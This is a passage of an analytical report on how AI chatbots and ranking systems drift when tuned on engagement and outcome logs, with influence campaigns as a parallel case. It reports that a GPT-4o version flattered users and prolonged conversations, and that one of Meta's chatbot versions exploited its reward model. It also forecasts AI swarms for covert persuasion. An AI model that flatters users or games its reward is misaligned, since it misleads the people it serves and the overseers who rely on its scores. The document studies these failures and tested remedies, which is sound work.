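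For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested those on users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH too readily prolonged conversations and praised the user, but the company released it.

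The flattering version of GPT‑4o also won on daily return, at least for as long as the test lasted, which matters because return visits might seem a better target than ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. To catch the problem, a measure of long-term satisfaction would have to cover a much longer period than the test did.

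The rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI returned to a March version known as GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the overly sycophantic versions. The company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Employees told the Times that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, and the chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings show that such a signal can have this effect. But the model's standing instructions may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's claim that the model had instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". OpenAI says that changing the instructions removed much of the harm before the rollback. That fits this explanation, but the new instructions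 could also have suppressed a habit learned in training. A version trained the same way without the ratings would help separate the two causes, but neither OpenAI nor the Times describes one.

The cases of harm are even weaker evidence about training. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are serious, but with hundreds of millions of users, some crises would occur under any version, and some of the conversations began before HH existed. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have happened anyway.

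In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. According to VentureBeat, the company had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%, then promised a warmer model after users complained. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI told the Times that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that ChatGPT is useful because people come back to it. That is partly true, but HH had also scored well on how often users came back.

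### Chatbots tuned to keep people talking

Some companies have made engagement the explicit target for chatbots. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues described an early example at Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters. They trained a reward model on logged signs of interest, such as whether a user continued the conversation. At each turn, the chatbot wrote several possible replies and sent the highest-scoring one. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The tests show that a system can learn from such logs to hold attention, but we can't tell from longer conversations whether the users were better off.

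Meta has since published a much more detailed account. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model trained on these rankings guided the reinforcement learning.

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight versions against control groups for a week each, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in "breadth", which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in "depth", which reflects how much they used them. Depth leaves out people who did not use the characters, so it could rise just because casual users left. Breadth is the safer figure because it counts everyone in the test.

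Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, a record. But breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to write replies that scored well with the reward model rather than replies that users liked. Meta's researchers now treat an unusually high score as a warning and try to keep this figure below 65%.

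Nie and colleagues also tried to predict which replies would earn a thumbs-up, and had problems like OpenAI's. Users often left a clarifying question unrated but gave the final answer a thumbs-up, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Many ratings also came at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking the user and saying goodnight, so the predictor learned to favour flattery. They concluded that such predictors were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, and used them only to help choose examples for the model to imitate.

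A habit can spread even when the reward model cannot detect it. In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues tracked length, emojis, positive tone, preachiness, refusals and other features of replies, but did not list factual accuracy among their measures. The nearest evidence comes from standard exams for language models. Version 7 scored 79.5% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.6% for the Llama model it was based on, and 50.5% on hard mathematics, compared with 68.0%. These results show that a model can become more engaging to talk to while getting worse at answering questions. They do not show how tuning on users' behaviour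 affects accuracy, because Meta finished version 7 before the public launch and had changed many things at once.

Return visits are harder to defend as a target in mental health care, where a person who recovers may no longer need the product. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report on Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each of eight cycles, AI agents studied logs of past conversations and proposed new instructions for the chatbot. The company tested the proposals on users for about 48 hours and usually adopted the one with the highest next-day return rate.

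Multiplying the winners' measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4%. After correcting for the winner's curse, the researchers put the total at 13.2%. The correction lowers the average gain for each of the seven successful cycles from almost 4% to a little under 2%. Only two of the eight tests were convincing on their own.

Slingshot kept no group of users on the original instructions, because its policy forbids leaving people with a version it believes is worse. The total therefore comes from a chain of short tests and has never been checked by a direct comparison with the original. The researchers defend return visits as a proxy partly because people who used Ash more also showed larger improvements in depression scores. This could just as well mean that people who were already improving kept using it. The company has safeguards that the other chatbot reports don't describe. Clinicians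 review every proposal, and one that does worse on automated tests for safety or sycophancy cannot be chosen, however many users return.

### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

Ranking systems had similar changes of target years earlier. YouTube once relied heavily on clicks, which rewarded videos that had misleading titles and that people soon stopped watching. In 2012 it switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, its vice president of engineering, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%, a loss the company accepted because it thought viewers were getting more value.

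People can also watch for a long time and regret it, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts watch time as "valued" only if the video earns four or five stars. Most people don't answer surveys, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

Goodrow also reported that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If so, sensational content was reducing watch time, contrary to what many critics assume. This evidence is useful because Goodrow had access to the data, but YouTube chose which result to publish while defending itself against criticism, and outsiders cannot examine the test.

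Surveys bring the target closer to what viewers want, but they do not measure whether a video is true. If a video convinces someone that vaccines are dangerous, that person may well give it five stars. YouTube therefore also uses human evaluators to judge how reliable sources are on subjects such as news and medicine.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends. The Wall Street Journal described the results in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), using internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. Under the new scoring, a like earned a post one point, a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. People also write long comments when they are furious,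 and the score did not distinguish these from affectionate ones. Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts.

According to the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021), the documents also show that Facebook for a time gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company cut the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

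This is stronger evidence than most of the independent feed studies could offer, because Facebook changed one weight in its own ranking and looked directly at misinformation. It also suggests that Facebook gained nothing from part of the harm. Employees wrote these documents for colleagues, so they had less reason to flatter the company than they would have had in a public report. But a critic of the company selected the documents, and the press accounts give the conclusions without the data behind them.

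Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied in October 2021 that the company had made the 2018 change knowing that people would spend less time on the site, because research suggested it would be better for their well-being. He also said that advertisers do not want to appear beside angry content. The company had reported early in 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had reduced use by about 50 million hours a day. His reply is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook designed the change to keep people scrolling, but not to the researchers' warnings about what the new score rewarded. The Journal reported that in 2020 he resisted extending one of the researchers' remedies to all posts if it would noticeably reduce the interactions the company was counting.

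Political parties in several European countries also noticed the change, and told Facebook that it had pushed them towards attacking their opponents. One Polish party's social media team said that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the algorithm. Experiments on individual readers cannot detect this effect on the supply of posts. But the evidence here is the parties' own word, and a party that has turned to negative campaigning has an interest in blaming Facebook.

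## Political campaigns and covert influence operations

The Polish party inferred from its own posts that attacks did better. Many American campaigns learn more systematically, by testing their advertisements in randomised experiments before paying to broadcast them. The companies that run these tests keep the results and, over several elections, build up an outcome log of political persuasion.

### An archive of campaigns' own experiments

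Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed such a log from the testing company Swayable. It covers 146 experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning groups tested 617 video advertisements around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. In each experiment, people watched either a campaign's advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers received every experiment of this type, so campaigns could not hold back disappointing results.

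| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The last column leaves out the random error in each experiment, so it reflects real differences between advertisements, which average about half the size of the typical effect. These differences are small in absolute terms, but an advertisement 50% better than average is valuable to a campaign that will show it to millions of people.

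The researchers also checked whether the better advertisements had anything in common. Assistants coded each advertisement for features that academics or campaign professionals think matter, including negative tone, emotion, new facts, the type of person speaking and how hard it pushes the viewer. The only consistent result in 39 comparisons across elections was that pushier advertisements did more to improve opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, though they did not reliably win more votes. Features that went with larger effects in 2018 did not do so in 2020. Even within one set of elections, the main features together explained at most about a third of the variation in effects on vote choice, and sometimes none.

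### What old campaign logs can teach a model

A model trained on the 2018 results would have learned what won that year, but those patterns no longer held in 2020. The winner's curse may explain some of this failure, but circumstances had also changed. An advertisement about a candidate's experience may work differently once an opponent has attacked that experience. Propensity weighting can't correct for such changes in how voters respond.

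Suppose a campaign has five advertisements whose true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Hewitt and colleagues found. A perfect test would pick the best of the five, which on average has 59% more effect than one chosen at random. A model that could predict a tenth of the variation from old results would pick one with 19% more effect on average, but it would do no better than random choice if the old patterns had disappeared.

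A language model might find patterns in the scripts that human coders missed, and the researchers acknowledge that features they did not test might predict better. But 617 advertisements is a small sample to learn from, and any new pattern would still have to hold in the next election.

Swayable warns of a related selection bias in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*. It calculated how well advertisements on each political issue had performed in 2025, but advised against relying on the averages because they mostly reflect the quality of the messages that campaigns chose to test. If campaigns happened to assign their best writers to health care, a model trained on the log would overestimate how persuasive the issue itself is. The top tenth of advertisements did well whatever the issue. Swayable sells tests and so benefits when campaigns keep testing, but its warning is consistent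 with the independent analysis.

Running new tests looks much more useful than relying on old patterns. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million, and found it best to spend 10% to 13% of the budget on producing and testing alternative advertisements. Testing favoured rich campaigns, which won votes for about $50 less each than small ones did. The simulations assume that differences between advertisements in a survey shrink in proportion when the advertisements go on air. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The evidence that results last for a while is better. When researchers retested policy advertisements after six months, those that had done better the first time tended to do better again.

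The archive provides evidence against the fear that attacks or emotional appeals always win, which would lead every campaign that tests its messages to use them. It provides little evidence about honesty, because the coders recorded whether an advertisement offered facts but not whether those facts were true.

### Manipulative fundraising emails

Fundraising emails produce results faster than television advertisements, and those results are donations rather than survey answers. In 2015 Michigan Public reported that most political operations test meticulously to see which appeals work best. It described supporters' inboxes filling with outraged reactions to the news and invitations such as Hillary Clinton's "dinner?"

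In *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, Mathur and colleagues (2023) examined more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations during the 2020 US election cycle, looking for six tactics that push people to open a message. Three of these deceive the recipient, for example by making an email look like part of an existing conversation, and the median active sender used them 5% of the time. The other three, which include sensational clickbait, exploit curiosity or apply pressure without directly deceiving anyone, and the median active sender used them 37% of the time. By collecting emails at different locations in the US, the researchers also showed that senders refine these tactics through A/B tests.

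We would expect this pattern if campaigns kept whichever tactics raised the most money. Suppose a campaign sends an honest subject line to 10,000 supporters and a fake reply to another 10,000. If the honest one raises $1,000 and the fake reply raises $1,200, staff who go by the donations will send the fake reply to everyone else. People who feel tricked and stop reading won't affect that day's total. After many such tests, the campaign could be routinely misleading its supporters without ever having decided to.

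But the emails do not prove that this happened. Mathur and colleagues could see what senders tried, but not how much each version raised in donations. Campaigns may also copy one another or hire the same consultants, so a tactic could spread without raising any extra money. And since all six tactics aim to get an email opened, senders may have been selecting for opens, which need not lead to donations.

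The gap between 5% and 37% also needs explaining. If outright deception reliably raised the most money, senders who cared only about money would presumably use it more. They may have had scruples or feared complaints, or the deceptive versions may have raised less. Researchers would need the campaigns' own test results to distinguish these explanations and see whether honest versions lost and were then dropped.

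### What the Social Design Agency counted as success

Covert operators also keep records. In 2024 an anonymous source gave journalists in Germany and Estonia about 3,000 internal files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian company that works for the Kremlin. The SDA helped run Doppelgänger, a campaign that began in 2022 and used fake copies of Western news sites to weaken support for Ukraine.

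Some of the files resemble an ordinary advertiser's log. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) analysed 480 screenshots that staff had taken of Facebook's advertising software. One advertisement aimed at Italy reached 71,677 people and drew 222 clicks, about three per thousand people. Between May and July 2022, the advertisements in the screenshots had at least 15.2 million views and 74,000 clicks, roughly one click per 200 views.

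The company gave more prominence to its press coverage and the size of its operation. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, examined the files and discussed them in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the company's work. In some documents, the company boasted about this coverage before giving any figures on what its staff had done, and a promotional video made for the Russian presidential administration mentioned it in the first sentence. According to Laine and Morozova (2024), a video in the leak also advertised "300 media outlets" and "20 think tanks", which are claims about the operation's size rather than its effect.

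Staff also counted fact-checks. For one document, they calculated what share of posts by a fact-checking organisation in each of four countries concerned the company's material from January to September 2023. Bouchaud and colleagues report that staff declared the campaign a success in France and Germany, its two target countries, and recommended expanding to Italy and Spain. The comparison is weak evidence of influence, because fact-checkers will naturally find more of a campaign's material in the countries where it publishes most.

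Counting fact-checks as a measure of success inherently favours falsehood, whereas counting clicks does so only in some conditions. Fact-checkers mainly write about claims that look false, so an accurate message would score close to zero, while an obvious fabrication could score highly even if nobody believed it.

The company had more ambitious goals for Germany. CeMAS, a German research organisation, reports that the company wanted approval of the far-right party AfD to rise and approval of the Greens to fall. Approval ratings do at least measure public opinion, but prices, immigration and the parties' own conduct also affect them. The company could therefore claim credit for a two-point AfD gain even if its work had not changed anyone's vote.

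There is some evidence that the operators experimented. *Doppelgänger*, a report by Bavaria's domestic intelligence agency (BayLfV), used technical data from servers behind the campaign and found an early phase of tests and editorial variants, followed by a settled process from October 2023. Traffic peaked at almost 160,000 clicks in January 2024, and then clicks from Facebook fell sharply. The agency could see how often people in each country had clicked on each item, so the operators probably could too. They therefore seem to have had a usable log of outcomes, but the findings do not show whether they used it to choose later messages.

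### Inflated self-reporting

The company's reports have a bias separate from selection bias. The people who recorded the results had a reason to make them look good, because their funding depended on the results. Rid argues that the company's most important audience was its client in the Kremlin rather than the public in Germany or America. He found that it claimed credit for events without good evidence, such as by suggesting that an American politician had amplified its material. He compares this to the Cold War, when people who ran such operations overstated how clearly they could measure their effects and later admitted that they had done so to get money and promotions.

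Exaggerated results can mislead a system that learns from the log when staff inflate some results more than others. Suppose one message changes 100 minds and another changes 20. If staff double both figures, the better message still ranks first, by 200 to 40. But people can exaggerate most where nobody can check. If the weaker message got into the newspapers and staff credit it with changing 300 minds, it will rank first, and a model trained on these reports will write more messages like it. Propensity weighting does not fix this, because the recorded response is wrong.

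A model trained this way would learn to produce content that impresses the people funding the work. In a covert operation, it could favour crude falsehoods that journalists notice quickly over subtle ones that deceive more people.

Outsiders can also inflate a campaign's apparent impact. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, conclude from the leaked papers that people have overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the company exploited countermeasures to strengthen its own position. Their institute at Lund University attributes the overestimate to "some Western analyses". The company could therefore record an alarmed article in the Western press as a success and use it to help win more funding.

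Press coverage has some value as a measure, however. Rid says that the company had a real effect, largely because its targets were so afraid of it. If the Kremlin wanted Westerners to worry about Russian interference, 163 press reports were a partial success. They are still poor evidence that the fake articles changed anyone's view of Ukraine.

Such reporting appears to have continued. *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes a later leak that includes an internal report from June 2025 on an effort to discredit Ukraine's president by claiming he had bought luxury property abroad.

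### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

Independent measurement can show that an operation's activity is a poor guide to its effect. Eady and colleagues (2023) linked repeated surveys of American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds, and looked for posts from accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 election. Only 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to these posts. Strong Republicans saw the most of them, and users saw far more posts from American news media and politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

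The study covered one platform and did not assign exposure at random, so it cannot rule out small effects or effects elsewhere. It also did not examine Russian military intelligence's theft and leaking of Democratic Party emails that year, which Jurecic and Rid consider the more effective operation.

These findings suggest that an operator would struggle to learn how to persuade people from such a campaign. If no message has a measurable effect on votes, a ranking by votes won mostly reflects luck. Likes and reposts would give a clearer ranking, but when most of the audience are strong partisans, they measure what pleases people who already agree. An operator who trained on them would probably get better at entertaining supporters but not at converting opponents.

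### OpenAI's account of two operations in 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to a Russian and an Iranian campaign. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* has a section on each campaign's internal reporting. The Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). The same tool can therefore help write both propaganda and the account of how well it worked, which makes a flattering report easier to produce. This is a risk, not a finding about these particular reports.

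The Russian operators controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the staff seem to have produced much of the centre's published research themselves, while the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Some of the operation's claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators placed or republished nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but their AI-written social media comments attracted little attention.

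A denial or a published article is easy to count and looks impressive in a report, but neither measures how many readers believed the claim. OpenAI also has an interest in making announcements like this one, because they show that it polices its product. It can see what people typed into ChatGPT, which is strong evidence of what they intended but much weaker evidence of what they achieved.

An operator can also use a chatbot to write comments without training it on how those comments perform, for example by asking ChatGPT for ten and posting them all.

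### The forecast of AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues (2026) predict in *Science* that covert operators will automate the learning as well. They describe "swarms" of AI agents that could run many social media accounts, infiltrate communities, test variations of a message continuously and spread the ones that do best. People would set the goal, but the agents could adapt much faster than human staff.

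Parts of a swarm that tests messages on the public and retrains itself on the results already exist separately. Political campaigns test their messages, and covert operators use language models to write theirs. In the laboratory, El and Zou trained models on simulated votes, and Hackenburg and colleagues used a log of real changes in attitude to make chatbots more persuasive. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists studies of simulated campaigns in which bots learn over many rounds. The Russian and Iranian cases show operators using AI, but they are not evidence of such a swarm.

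Such a swarm would find some responses much easier to learn from than others. In the 2018 experiments, advertisements typically differed in their effect on voting intentions by only 0.03 standard deviations. To identify the better of two such advertisements four times in five, a tester would need survey answers from about 1,600 viewers of each. For differences a third as large, as in the 2020 races below the presidency, the tester would need about 14,000 viewers of each. Agents posing as ordinary users can't easily get thousands of strangers to report their voting intentions honestly.

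Counting likes and replies costs almost nothing, so the forecast is most plausible for engagement. Agents could run huge numbers of tests, and would be under the same pressure to drift from accuracy as any other system that maximises engagement. They might also learn from one another by mistake if other bots liked their posts. It is much less certain that they would also become better at changing votes.

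Software that logs its own replies could reduce the old problem of staff misreporting their work to protect their salaries. But staff would still decide which figures to send to the client, and they could instruct the agents to maximise whatever the client likes to see.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody is doing this. Outsiders know about the operations that someone leaked or caught, and these may be the careless ones. The SDA kept its files on an online drive, and Bouchaud and colleagues could still open some of them months after the leak. A group that tested its messages well and protected its records better might not appear in the public evidence.

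## Tested ways to reduce the drift

A system tuned on past outcomes can go wrong because its log is misleading, because its choices distort later logs, or because its target leaves out the accuracy of its messages. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, random trials would help a seller of herbal tea estimate more accurately how many people click on a false claim, but they wouldn't give the seller a reason to drop it.

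### Randomising a small share of choices

Corrections such as inverse propensity weighting require the probability of each past choice, so the easiest remedy is to log that probability when the system makes the choice. This helps only if the choice was partly random. If a ranker always shows its highest-scoring item, methods that rely on random variation in the log become severely biased, according to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026).

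Some companies randomise a share of their system's choices. *OptiCover* (2026) describes a system that chooses which of several photos to display. Nine times in ten it shows the photo its model ranks highest, and otherwise it picks any eligible photo with equal probability. It logs all the candidates, the choice and the response. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, describe a two-week trial in which the Chinese video app Kuaishou replaced some recommended videos with random ones. They published the responses to about 1.19 million random videos but withheld the replacement rate as commercially sensitive.

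Random entries make it easy to evaluate a new policy. An analyst keeps the entries where that policy would have made the same choice and averages the responses. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) traces this method to work from 2011. With 20 photos to choose from, only about one random entry in 20 will match, but the analyst needs no large weights.

The cost is the engagement that the favourite would have earned. Suppose a news site has a million page views a day, and 10% of readers click on the article its ranker favours, but only 2% click on an article picked at random. If the site randomises 1% of its choices, the click rate becomes:

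0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 2% = 9.92%

The site gets 99,200 clicks instead of 100,000, a loss of 0.8%, and gains 10,000 random views a day. If it has 100 articles, each receives about 100 random views and two clicks from them, too few to tell a good article from a bad one. A film service could wait a month and collect 3,000 random views of each film, but most news is out of date by then. Randomising 10% of choices would give the news site ten times as much data but reduce its clicks by 8%.

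Companies can learn more from each random choice by limiting which items they try. In a simulation with 10,000 items, Douglas and colleagues compared choosing at random from all of them with choosing at random from the ten that looked best. To evaluate a policy that also chose among the best ten, a thousand log entries from the ten-item version gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from the full version. This method would not have helped the health charity's plain explanation, because it tries only items that already look good.

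*Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che, 2025) gives a method for adjusting the share of random choices over time, and finds that the best schedule depends heavily on how much traffic arrives between model updates.

The measured benefits vary. In *PinDCO*, Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Pinterest ad-selection model with and without data from random choices, keeping the amount of data constant. Without the random data, the model's improvement over the old system on one test of prediction fell only from 0.171% to 0.164%.

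Ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no gain in engagement, or a loss, according to *Long-Term Value of Exploration* by Su, Wang and colleagues at Google (2023). Both groups of users choose from the same videos, so when one group discovers a good video, the other benefits too. To measure the benefits separately, the researchers divided the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users would see only their own 5% of the videos. In one group, the system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. That group had 58.5% more videos that went on to earn more than 1,000 positive responses within a week, after leaving those slots.

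The gap between the groups widened over time because creators whose videos were in the exploring group made more videos that succeeded. This design can therefore detect some changes in what people post that experiments on individual readers miss. But Su and colleagues did not measure whether the videos were accurate. A site that randomises among unchecked messages will send some people falsehoods, so it should screen them for accuracy first.

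A trial in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's list of planned experiments, will test feedback loops more directly. Its researchers plan to run parallel versions of a live news feed until March 2027 and measure how much early luck determines which publishers get attention. One registered design adjusts a post's ranking for how many people have seen it. The researchers expect that spreading attention more widely may also make it harder to predict which posts succeed.

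### Keeping some users off the new system

A feedback loop may take months to change an audience, but most companies test a new ranking for only a week or two. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-Term*, warned that the effect measured in a short test does not always predict the long-term effect. A company can instead keep a small random group of users on a different version of the ranking for months or years and compare them with everyone else.

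Two reports collect results from such groups. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, combine public evidence and leaked documents with a workshop attended by staff from seven large platforms. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) adds further cases. In these three, the early result pointed the wrong way:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
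|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook removed several quality signals from some users' rankings | After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active overall |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was higher than in the comparison group |

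A company that judged these changes by their early results would have rejected the two improvements and dropped the quality signals. But companies have more reason to publish cases where quality helped in the long run, so these three cases do not show how often it does.

*Evaluating for the long term* also reports that a ranking change can take about a month to show half of its long-run effect on daily use. If the remaining effect keeps halving each month, the share visible after t months is 1 − (1/2)ᵗ. A two-week test would show about 29% of the long-run effect, and a three-month test about 88%. The formula does not apply to effects that change direction, like those in the table.

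Comparison groups reduce engagement when their users get the less engaging version. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed starting in 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that those users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. If 1% of all users were in such a group, the company would lose about 0.4% of its tweet views.

The groups also have to be large. In the earlier example, 100 of 2,000 readers left in an ordinary month, and the false message drove away three more. A company would need about 340,000 readers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference in one month. A company may also object to leaving people with a version it believes is worse, as Slingshot did with its mental health chatbot.

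Comparing two rankers on separate groups of users can give the wrong result, even with large groups, if both rankers train on the same data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this *symbiosis bias*. If a new ranker shows more recent posts and users engage with them, the old ranker learns from those responses and starts to behave more like the new one. Training each ranker only on its own users' data would prevent this, but a ranker with 1% of the users would have far less data. People in the two groups can also influence each other, for instance by sharing posts.

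To learn whether a ranking misinforms people, a company would also have to ask both groups factual questions.

### Surveys, quality ratings and dislikes

The clearest published effect on accuracy comes from a 15-day test in 2020, when Facebook added to its ranking of political posts a prediction of whether each user would say in a survey that a post was "worth your time". Cunningham and colleagues report that this reduced views of misinformation by 12%, but give no figure for the effect on engagement.

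Platforms usually show such questions to a random sample of users, so the answers suffer less from selection bias than clicks do. A model then predicts everyone else's answers, as at YouTube. One platform at the workshop said its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. A correlation this weak is poor for guessing what one person thinks of one post, but it can still help a ranker that picks from many posts, as the earlier bell-curve example showed.

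Survey results depend on how the question is worded. Workshop participants often got different answers when they asked "Does this post make you angry?" than when they asked whether it would make other people angry. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey served partly to justify demoting posts that Facebook already considered false.

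*Quality ratings* score a post without regard to who is viewing it. The scores may come from paid raters, software trained on their judgments, or simple rules about a website's reputation. Workshop participants often found that quality scores and predicted engagement were negatively correlated, especially for political and health content, but they generally believed that many quality signals increase long-term retention. The best public evidence for this comes from Facebook's removal of such signals for some users. The biggest differences came from removing signals that identified clickbait and ad-heavy pages, so the result may not apply to polished falsehoods.

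Negative feedback helps too, although people rarely give it. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict which posts a user would dismiss and used its predictions in ranking. "Worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

Broader measures of engagement can prevent some harm without any survey. At Pinterest, two rival ad-selection systems raised clicks on advertisements by 1.49% and 1.70%, but reduced successful visits, in which people clicked, saved or shared anything, by 0.24% and 0.12%. Larger advertisements were pushing other content down the page. Hao and colleagues added a penalty for size, and their full system raised ad clicks by 3.09% and successful visits by 0.04%. However, successful visits are still a measure of engagement and may include clicks on something false.

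### Ranking by approval across opposed groups

Another signal is whether people who usually disagree both approve of something. Community Notes, a feature of X, uses this to choose which user-written corrections to attach to posts. Users rate a proposed note, and software fits a model of roughly this form to the ratings:

expected rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's broad helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

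The software infers people's viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. It then selects notes by how helpful people find them across viewpoints, using a separate term in its model to account for support that comes from one side.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning users rate whether two notes are helpful. The first note gets votes from 90% of the left and 10% of the right, for a total of 74. The second gets votes from 60% of each side, for a total of 60. The first note would win a simple vote, but if both viewpoints count equally, the second wins by 60% to 50%. Recruiting a thousand like-minded raters therefore helps a campaign much less than it would in a simple vote.

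In 2022 Twitter's researchers found that notes selected this way scored higher both on helpfulness and on correcting false information. An internal Facebook study in 2020 similarly found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

Agreement is still only a proxy for accuracy. The first note in the example might be the accurate one, perhaps because it corrects a false claim that most right-leaning users believe. Both sides can also make the same mistake. The method is most useful where partisan loyalty is the main reason people misjudge a claim.

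### Five alternative rankers over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested cross-group approval alongside four other ways of ranking. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Participants kept the platforms' own rankings or received one of these:

- Constructive posts and comments moved up.
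- Constructive posts and comments moved up, and toxic ones moved down.
- Posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats or Republicans replaced other political posts.
- Posts that a language model expected both parties to value replaced other political posts.
- Posts from 95 credible news sources joined the feed, up to 15% of its content.

On average, the five rankers reduced a measure of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Only two rankers had a statistically significant effect individually: the one that also demoted toxic posts (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044). The ranker based on cross-party approval had an effect in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. That ranker also used a language model's predictions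 of what each party would like, whereas Community Notes uses real ratings.

The effect on engagement was small and differed by platform. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The increase suggests that X's own ranking was not the best possible at holding attention. The cross-party ranker, however, reduced time on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly those whose feeds had extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

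None of the rankers detectably improved people's knowledge of the news, not even the one that added news. Of the outcomes measured, news knowledge is the closest to accuracy, and this result suggests that a less divisive feed does not necessarily leave people better informed.

The trial probably understates what a platform could achieve, because it changed only desktop feeds and gave people who write posts no new incentive. But the researchers found effects on only three of the ten main outcomes they tested, and the evidence for reduced hostility is too weak to rule out chance. The independent trial that demoted partisan hostility on X found a similar effect on warmth towards the other party, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

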